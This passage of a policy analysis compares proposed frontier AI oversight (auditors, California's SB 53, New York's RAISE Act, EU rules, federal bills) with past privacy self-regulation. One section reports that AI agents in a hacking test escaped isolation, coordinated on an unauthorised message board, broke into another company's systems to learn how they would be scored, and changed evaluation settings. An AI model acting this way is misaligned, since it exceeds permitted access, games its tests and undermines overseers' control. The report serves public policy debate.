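AI auditors would most resemble the seals in how they compete for customers. The company would still choose its verifier, and TRUSTe's easier seal attracted far more customers than BBBOnLine's stricter one. A licence sets a minimum standard, but verifiers that meet it could still compete to be the quickest and least troublesome. The threat of losing the licence would discourage this only if the government finds out that an approval was wrong, which could take years, since catastrophes are rare and a lax verifier may never have one. The FTC did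 not act against TRUSTe until 2014. The July text partly addresses the problem with rules on conflicts of interest, mandatory reports on verifiers' funding, and a yearly review by Congress's auditors of whether verifiers remain independent of the industry.

The standard is also loose. Protection would count as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a company that expects enormous benefits could justify a great deal of risk. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, calls verification a "crash test" of the products. Crash tests use an agreed speed and barrier, whereas the July text defines an assessment mainly as a review of frameworks, governance, monitoring and safeguards. If verifiers read that definition narrowly, they could end up certifying management systems, as the chemical industry's auditors did with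 no measurable effect on emissions.

### Government evaluators inside companies

The third bill, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would use government evaluators instead of private verifiers. The evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and the government could block a release.

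This removes the fee and the company's choice of checker, the two features that did most to weaken the seals. It might also be practical. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argued that with only about five frontier developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from nothing. It was discussing a different proposal, under which a government office would evaluate models before release but could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if the office missed its deadline. The Institute objected that such a review would be only as effective as the office's staffing allowed.

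The same applies to evaluators inside companies, who would need skills that AI companies pay very well for. They might also come to share the views of the people they work beside, a common worry about regulatory capture. They would answer to political appointees, so they would be independent of the company but not of an administration that wanted a model released. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

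The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund private evaluators, so they would not depend on pleasing the companies they test. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that any auditor also needs records that companies made as events happened, or oversight begins too late. This seems especially important for agents, because an auditor who arrives a month later can examine only what the company chose to log.

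### Why AI auditors might do better

TRUSTe licensed over a thousand sites and skipped many of their annual reviews. An auditor of frontier AI would have only a few clients and could spend months on each. Journalists, legislators and rival researchers would read its reports closely. Hardly anyone examined the seal programs' work until Edelman tested it.

The adverse selection that Edelman found should also be weaker. All six signatories agreed to hire an auditor, so the companies with the most to hide won't be more likely than the others to have one. But those companies could still pick the most lenient auditor.

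METR's inquiry suggests that some of the likely auditors are also researchers whose careers depend more on finding dangerous behaviour than on collecting fees. At least one client is also asking for stricter checks. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September. The companies behind the privacy seals, by contrast, mostly offered them as a substitute for law.

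However, having few clients also makes an auditor more dependent on each one. TRUSTe could have lost any one site with little effect, but an auditor with two AI companies as clients would lose half its business if one left, and would have almost nobody to replace it with. Close scrutiny may also fade, as it did with privacy after 2001. AI auditors will probably be much more competent than the seal programs, but the Accord's terms give little reason to think they will be more independent.

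### What to watch for

The first evidence should be the names of the auditors that companies hire. Hiring specialists who test models themselves would be encouraging. Hiring firms that mainly review paperwork or sell the company other services would be less so. The contracts matter as much, especially whether they let auditors examine models that a company uses only internally and publish without its permission. Full publication is unrealistic because some details would help attackers, and NTIA's report warned that outside scrutiny can make companies less honest in their own internal reviews. But an auditor could still publish its verdict, the access it had and the version of the model it tested.

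The standards due on 31 January will show whether auditors have grounds to fail a company. They would constrain companies if they specified test results that must delay a release, but every company could pass if they required only a documented process.

After that, the best evidence will be the first bad report and whether the company keeps the auditor who wrote it. A year of clean reports would prove little, since the companies might deserve them. Those reports would look much worse if reporters or outside researchers then uncovered a serious incident that an auditor with access had missed.

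## Who is shaping AI law, and does it copy company promises?

The Accord leaves each company free to decide what its safety rules contain and whether to keep them. California and New York have gone further, with laws that require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The European Union imposes similar duties through its AI Act and a code of practice. Much of what these laws require resembles what the companies were already promising. This resemblance could be a sign of regulatory capture or lock-in, or lawmakers may have started from the only tested model they had.

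### Making companies follow their own frameworks

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Each of these large developers must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors and the security of its model weights. The company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. But the law sets no thresholds and requires no particular safeguards. A company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new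 version and a justification within 30 days. So the law, which had taken effect less than two months earlier, did not stop Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause.

SB 53 works much like California's 2003 law on website privacy policies. Both laws made a voluntary document compulsory and the company's own words enforceable, but left most of the substance to the company. Under SB 53, for example, a developer can accept a high level of risk if its framework allows it. In the bill's opening findings, legislators acknowledged that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as best practice. They wanted a law because not all developers were reporting enough.

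Still, SB 53 requires the large developers it covers to publish a framework, which some companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not done in 2025. These developers must also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they can't punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities. The 2003 law had no comparable reporting or whistleblower rules.

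New York's RAISE Act largely copies California's SB 53. New York's legislators declared that their state was "leading the world" in AI innovation, as California's had said of their own. The act's final text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers the same ten subjects as SB 53, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few qualifiers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 27 March 2026.

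Some of New York's changes are stricter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, calls parts of the act a "marked departure" from California's. The most important change is probably a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules without going back to the legislature. Developers pay for this office, as websites paid TRUSTe, but they can't switch to a more lenient regulator.

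The EU's AI Act goes further than either state. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. A company that signs it must write a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. It must also send the framework to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show that they comply with the act in some other way. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The arrangement resembles the safe harbor in the American children's privacy law, except that independent experts drafted the code instead of the industry.

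| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish in more detail and follow | Send to the AI Office and follow |
| Who decides how much risk is acceptable | The company | The company | The company, subject to the AI Office |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
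| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

For a company with revenue of $20 billion a year, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million. California's $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of that revenue, although a long breach might count as several violations.

The state laws also define a reportable incident narrowly. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, whereas signatories of the EU code must report such a theft within five days. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A developer would have to report a break-in like this to California only if someone was hurt, the damage was on the scale of a catastrophe, or the model had deceived the developer to get around its controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

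Computing power is a weak way to decide which models to cover, because a developer that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computing power could fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes.

### What the FTC can already enforce

Even without these laws, a company that breaks a public safety promise may face FTC enforcement. *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the first White House commitments, argued that the FTC could enforce them under its deception authority, as it had against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor or advertising codes. Vague wording doesn't always protect a company, because the FTC judges the overall impression a statement leaves on a reasonable consumer. According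 to the commentary, the promises to test models and report their limits were specific enough to enforce immediately, and states have nearly identical powers.

I think this is right about clear lies, such as a company claiming to have run tests it never ran. But the FTC's deception authority doesn't cover a company that promises nothing or rewrites its framework before departing from it. It is also a poor fit for catastrophic risks, because it protects customers from misleading claims that matter to them. Few people choose a chatbot because of its maker's policy on biological weapons, and the victims of an attack might never have been customers. The FTC also can't normally fine a company for a first deception, only for violating the order that follows.

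SB 53 avoids some of these problems. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for failing to follow its framework, even if no one relied on it, and the law separately bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Enforcement also doesn't depend on the FTC's priorities. The 2023 commentary predicted that the FTC would probably enforce the companies' commitments, but in July 2026 the agency was working on a statement that federal law may override some state AI laws.

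### How the state bills shrank

California's legislature had first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and be able to shut their models down.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. Opponents argued that it would drive developers out of California, that Congress should handle the subject, and that it would hurt companies that release their models' weights, since they can't control what others do with the models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading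 AI companies.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by cost and size, regardless of their use. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which also singles out models by size. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, calls SB 1047 a stricter version of SB 53. That strictness was probably a bigger obstacle than the veto message suggested.

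Legislators then weakened SB 53 itself before passing it, according to an official analysis by the California Legislature. New York's RAISE Act was weakened even more. The version the legislature first passed allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to *Guide to the RAISE Act*. An earlier draft also required outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

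| Provision | Earlier version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| SB 53: risk assessments of internal models | Public | Confidential summaries for the state |
| SB 53: false statements | Banned | Allowed if reasonable and made in good faith |
| SB 53: whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| RAISE Act: maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
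| RAISE Act: outside audits | Required | Not required |

All of these changes eased the requirements on developers, but a list of amendments doesn't show who asked for them. Some can reasonably be defended, since publishing an assessment of an internal model could help an attacker, and a company shouldn't face a penalty for an honest forecast that turns out wrong, especially when tests are unreliable. The lower fines are harder to defend on safety grounds. Hochul said she rewrote the RAISE Act because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Not every late change favoured the companies, since the fees that pay for New York's new office appeared only in the final version.

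SB 53's official sponsors were also advocacy groups, including Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to another analysis by the California Legislature. They presumably accepted a bill close to existing practice because the governor had just vetoed a stronger one and might sign this one. Such a compromise is enough to produce a weak law even if companies write none of it.

The weak version, SB 53, then became the model. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Hochul rewrote New York's law to match it within months. This looks like early lock-in, but New York can easily change course because its law allows the state to write new rules, which most state privacy laws do not.

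### Money in the midterms

AI companies and their backers also spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Most of the money came from two networks of super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The two founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among its other biggest donors. The other network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In total, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

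The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

Its money achieved little in the general election. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on South Carolina's Republican Senate candidate, who lost, as did most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races. A few days before the vote, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Critics told him that the companies had underestimated how unpopular AI was becoming.

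But election results are a poor measure of influence. The networks copied a cryptocurrency super PAC that punished candidates who favoured regulation. Such campaigns are partly meant to frighten other legislators, and nobody can count the bills that frightened legislators decide not to introduce. On the other hand, legislators may have learned from the Bores race that they can expect $15 million of help if they write an AI law.

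### The campaign for preemption

Many in the industry want Congress to override state AI laws so that they don't have to follow different rules in different states. Companies made the same argument about privacy laws. Congress has been reluctant, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Trump administration then tried to override state laws without a statute.

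A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain federal broadband funds. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposed statement under which federal law could implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had complained about the FTC's workshops in the 1990s, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

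The pressure may already have worked in Colorado. Its 2024 AI Act imposed duties on companies whose systems help make decisions such as who gets a job or a loan. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a law based mainly on notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center said the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Notice outlasted the privacy principles that cost companies more in much the same way. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that other states were still regulating AI.

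Congress is arguing over what the states would get in exchange for preemption. A House draft released that month by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

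Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower clause that would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. In November Trahan proposed making the federal rules a floor instead, so that stricter state laws would still apply. Congress did the same for bank customers' privacy in 1999.

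Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reported on 11 September that negotiators were discussing a draft that would impose a "duty of care" on AI companies. Companies would have to design their models with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of models it considered unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. In return, states could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as help with building nuclear or biological weapons. According to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, senators also considered letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

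A duty of care would depart from the 1990s model because a company could follow its own framework perfectly and still break the law. But Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not settled who would run the safety tests. On 29 September, the day of the Accord, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks were at a standstill. The talks had stalled before the signing, so the Accord can't have caused the standstill, though it may have made restarting them less urgent.

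Whether preemption favours industry therefore depends on the federal law that replaces the state laws. Replacing SB 53 with the Senate's duty of care would probably protect people better than SB 53 does. A federal law that overrode the states and required only published frameworks would make the weakest standard permanent and prevent states from improving on it, though state improvements have produced most of the progress in American privacy law. The argument that state laws create a patchwork is also weaker for frontier safety than it was for privacy, since New York has copied California and the laws cover only a handful of companies.

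### Capture, disagreement or expertise

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how industry influences American rules. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that regulatory capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews help identify where to look for industry influence, but they can't show that any particular rule would have been different without the companies, because they record only what the experts believed.

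Honest disagreement can look much like self-interested opposition from outside. Someone with no stake in AI might oppose SB 1047 because nobody yet knew how to test for the harms it addressed, or because federal agencies know more about biological weapons than California does. It helps to ask whether an argument still holds up when it no longer helps the person making it. Newsom's objection to size-based thresholds did not last a year. The objection that outsiders can't yet test models reliably still stands, and companies aren't the only ones who make it.

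Reliance on company expertise is harder to judge, because governments do need it. In 2025 developers knew far more than any legislature about how to test their models, and their frameworks were the only ones anybody had tried. In SB 53's findings, legislators openly called for using industry expertise. Relying on it becomes dangerous when officials can't check what companies tell them, as happened when the Interior Department adopted the oil industry's own drilling standards. Europe had independent experts draft its code in a process with around a thousand participants, but the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory complained that model developers got separate workshops with the drafters.

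The AI companies can reply that some of them asked for binding rules, which internet companies rarely did in the 1990s. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September 2026. That same month, several leading AI executives called for slowing AI development, and AI-related shares fell worldwide.

These requests could be a subtler kind of capture. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that would hurt start-ups. The accusation fits Stigler's theory, since established companies can often bear the cost of a rule more easily than new ones. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which includes Anthropic but not most start-ups.

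A simpler explanation may be that companies support rules they already follow. Anthropic had already had a published framework for two years when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new from it while binding its less careful competitors. The endorsement was self-interested, but such laws also spread good practices to companies that wouldn't adopt them voluntarily. OpenAI's endorsement of the FRONTIER Act went beyond its existing practice, because the act would subject it to licensed outside verifiers. But the version it endorsed would also have stopped states from adding new duties.

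## What is pushing governments towards binding AI rules?

Privacy promises mostly became law when something alarming happened, a bill was ready, and companies faced a deadline they could not postpone. In 2026 the alarming events came quickly. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, states sued OpenAI, and polls showed that most Americans distrusted the leaders of AI companies. By early December members of Congress had also written three detailed bills on frontier AI, but companies faced no comparable deadline.

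### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI would score the test, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI also disclosed that on 19 July five agents had run commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings.

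Members of Congress responded within days. On 21 July Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, released a package of bills that included safety testing before release, according to The Framework (2026), a policy podcast. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down those systems (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would also let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026).

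The FRONTIER Act, which would license private verifiers to assess AI companies, reached the House on the same day as the kill switch bill. Its sponsors had been working on it longer, as Roll Call had covered a 269-page predecessor in early June. The break-in therefore brought the bill more attention but did not prompt it.

AI now seems to have the combination that worked best for privacy, a scandal and a ready bill. Congress passed the bank privacy rules about five months after Minnesota sued U.S. Bank, and California passed its consumer privacy act about three months after the Cambridge Analytica revelations. But in early December, more than four months after the Hugging Face break-in, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that bills on kill switches were still in committee. The privacy laws probably passed faster because companies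 stood to lose something by waiting. The banks wanted their mergers and Californian companies feared a ballot initiative, whereas OpenAI and its competitors could wait without losing anything.

AI also lacks official findings like those from the FTC's website surveys, as no federal agency has surveyed AI companies in that way. Whistleblowers and outside researchers can describe only what they happen to see. METR did the main public investigation of the break-in, but it is a private group that needed OpenAI's help. In September, dozens of organisations complained to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what advanced models can do. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and asked the Senate to have the government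 set binding safety standards instead of leaving this to companies. The signatories included Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies as well as AI safety groups, so the concern had spread beyond specialists.

### Lawsuits by the states

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms.

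On 16 November, California sued over the break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

These are allegations, and the cases could take years. The October complaints depend largely on differences between what OpenAI told customers and what its product did, which is how the FTC used its deception authority against websites, whereas California's complaint is about the safeguards themselves. If the state wins, AI companies will have reason to fear liability even where they have promised nothing, a situation that deception authority never covered. A settlement could also impose detailed duties on OpenAI, as a 1998 order did on GeoCities, but it would not bind other companies.

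The complaints about children and chatbots could lead Congress to do what it did in 1998, when it passed a privacy law for children and left adults' privacy to industry self-regulation. Protecting children from chatbots is easier to explain to voters than limiting what a company may do with an unreleased model. The groups that signed the September letter seem to have seen this risk. They wrote that chatbot rules for children also deserved attention, but listed them separately from the minimum any federal framework should contain.

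### What voters say they want

In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. An October AP-NORC poll found that most adults thought AI was developing too fast, and a poll published in December by the newsletter Transformer found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

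Support of 91% means that Republicans and Democrats largely agree, which is rare. But "guardrails" could describe almost anything, including the internal controls that companies promised in the Accord, so legislators can't use the poll to decide which bill to pass. Respondents also didn't have to weigh safety against cost or competition with China. When the FTC's majority cited polls about privacy in 2000, Commissioner Leary replied that people might care less than they told pollsters. The same doubt applies here, although the 2026 elections offer some evidence beyond polls. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, said AI had become a major campaign issue nationwide.

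Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman who is leaving office, expects the companies to get their way regardless. He argued that technology executives fund politicians and write the laws that regulate them, adding, "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it". The super PACs' poor results in November only partly weaken his argument, because their money may still make legislators cautious.

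### The unpublished federal framework

The Trump administration changed its approach before the break-in. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in what officials said and did afterwards. For months they had dismissed concerns about AI and national security, and their main response had been to try to override state safety laws. A demonstration of what a model could do changed their minds before anyone had reported serious harm from it. The privacy record has no close parallel, because cookies never alarmed officials in Washington in this way.

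At the start of June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly write that a bill requiring government approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

A voluntary review can work like a licence if companies think it unwise to release a model without the review. They have good reason to, because the government that does the reviews also buys their products, controls exports of the chips they use, and can make trouble for them in other ways. So the reviews probably constrain companies more than the Accord does, since the Accord has no reviewers outside the companies and the auditors they hire.

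The weakness of the reviews is secrecy, since by mid-October the administration had not published the framework for them. Conner lists several things this leaves unclear, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers have ever objected to a model. A licensing law would normally state what an applicant must show and how to appeal, and a company could sue an agency that ignored those rules. Websites in the 1990s at least had to publish the promises that the FTC enforced.

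The reviews also depend on Trump's executive order, which his successor could rescind, just as Trump rescinded Biden's order on AI. In the meantime, legislators who want to avoid a difficult vote can say that the government is already checking the models. The reviews would then forestall a law much as a company's voluntary program does.

### One objection in September

On 29 September, the day six companies signed the Accord, Warner asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would have required access to models before their release. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

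We can infer little from the objection about how the Senate would have voted, because it blocked only the attempt to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Senators often request unanimous consent when they expect a refusal, since it puts the objector's name on record. The bill's chances were slim anyway. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the November elections.

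Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, was negotiating his own AI safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Everett and Gold quote him as saying that the two parties had not agreed on it, that his committee could take it up only in the "lame duck" weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that". Privacy law had the same trouble for years. Most of the people involved favoured some law but could not agree on which one.

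### Three bills in December

The outline of the SAFE AI Act came out on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December. The next day Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. By then Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had revised the FRONTIER Act. All three bills would put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

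| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Binding safety standards | Yes, set by the government | A licence for each advanced model | None |
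| Who can stop a release | The Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding approval | The government, for dangerous models |
| Stricter state laws | Still apply | Still apply | Still apply |

The main dispute is over when the government has to act. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model, so a slow or understaffed regulator would delay the release. Under the other two bills, the government has to step in to stop a release, so a slow regulator would let a dangerous model through. The MONITOR Act is safer if the regulator is weak, but it would burden companies with every release.

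Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development and with AI systems that improve themselves. Under the bill, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into building them. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. These requirements resemble the limit on data collection that the FTC's staff left out of their 1998 privacy principles, because both restrict the activity itself, while most rules only require a company to describe or manage it.

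The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face was such a third party, since it was not taking part in OpenAI's test. This liability would not depend on anyone having read or relied on a safety promise, a requirement that defeated the airline passengers who sued over broken privacy policies.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months. The children's privacy law of 1998 had the same delay, from October 1998 to April 2000, and websites did not change much in the meantime. Frontier AI models have been changing much faster. The draft would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes these powers as targeted at "serious and immediate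 danger". During the 18-month delay, the government could therefore stop a model in an emergency, but it would not have its own evaluators in place to detect the emergency.

All three bills are at an early stage. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. When Beyer released the outline, he said the sponsors were seeking comments and working with the relevant committees. The act was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor in early December.

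The FRONTIER Act once had much broader support. Three Republicans and three Democrats backed the July version, including four members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, which would have to consider it (Restrepo, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). That version limited what states could require, and its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, said it would give developers "clear rules of the road" (quoted in Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan says she is still talking to Obernolte, but he has not formally joined her on the revision.

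The industry's main request to Congress is to override state laws, so an override could persuade companies to accept a bill they would otherwise resist, as permission to merge did for the banks in 1999. None of the December bills overrides state laws. That makes them better for people in states with strong laws, but it also removes the clearest reason for companies and their allies to accept them. Maloy presents the lack of an override as an attraction for Republicans, because it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

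### What January may change

Democrats take control of both the House and the Senate in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors of all three will have to reintroduce them. The new majority will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cruz will no longer chair the committee where his talks with Klobuchar stalled, although he can still object to unanimous consent.

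Committee chairs can also issue subpoenas. A committee that demanded OpenAI's internal records on the break-in, or the administration's unpublished framework, could produce the official account that AI has so far lacked. This subpoena power may be the most important change in the short term, because using it does not require the president's agreement.

An AI law needs the president's support unless two-thirds of each house vote to override a veto. Trump remains president until January 2029, and his administration has focused on the Accord and the voluntary reviews. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican votes to enact anything. Moran, who co-wrote the kill switch bill, argued in a December article that Republicans should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move quickly. He is launching a House caucus on AI safety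 with Beyer and another Democrat, George Whitesides of California.

Democrats don't agree among themselves either. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence, and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan has called for a pause and for a joint congressional committee modelled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from 1946. Whitesides says choosing between doing nothing and banning AI is "a false choice". Nuala O'Connor, a technology governance expert and former Walmart executive, told Newsweek it was uncertain whether a legal mechanism for an industry-wide pause existed. She also advised AI companies to expect some action on safety and to strengthen their internal controls now, so the threat of a law may already be changing what companies do.

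### How this compares with May 2000

In May 2000 the FTC had three years of survey results, a majority of commissioners in favour of a law, polls showing public concern and several bills in Congress. Congress still passed no general privacy law. The AI bills of December 2026 also have strong support in polls, but as with the privacy bills, Congress has no deadline to act on them.

Congress and the executive branch have almost reversed positions, however. In 2000 the FTC asked for a law. In 2026 some members of Congress are asking for one, while the administration prefers arrangements it can run itself. The change of power in January favours those members, whereas in 2001 the FTC's new chairman dropped the agency's request.

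Legislators can also learn from the privacy record and later failures. In September, Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the past decade had shown what happens when Congress leaves technology companies to regulate themselves. His main example was social media. Jacobs introduced her outline by saying that "no industry gets to police itself". In 2000, by contrast, the FTC's majority could cite disappointing surveys, but Commissioner Swindle could reasonably reply that self-regulation was young and improving.

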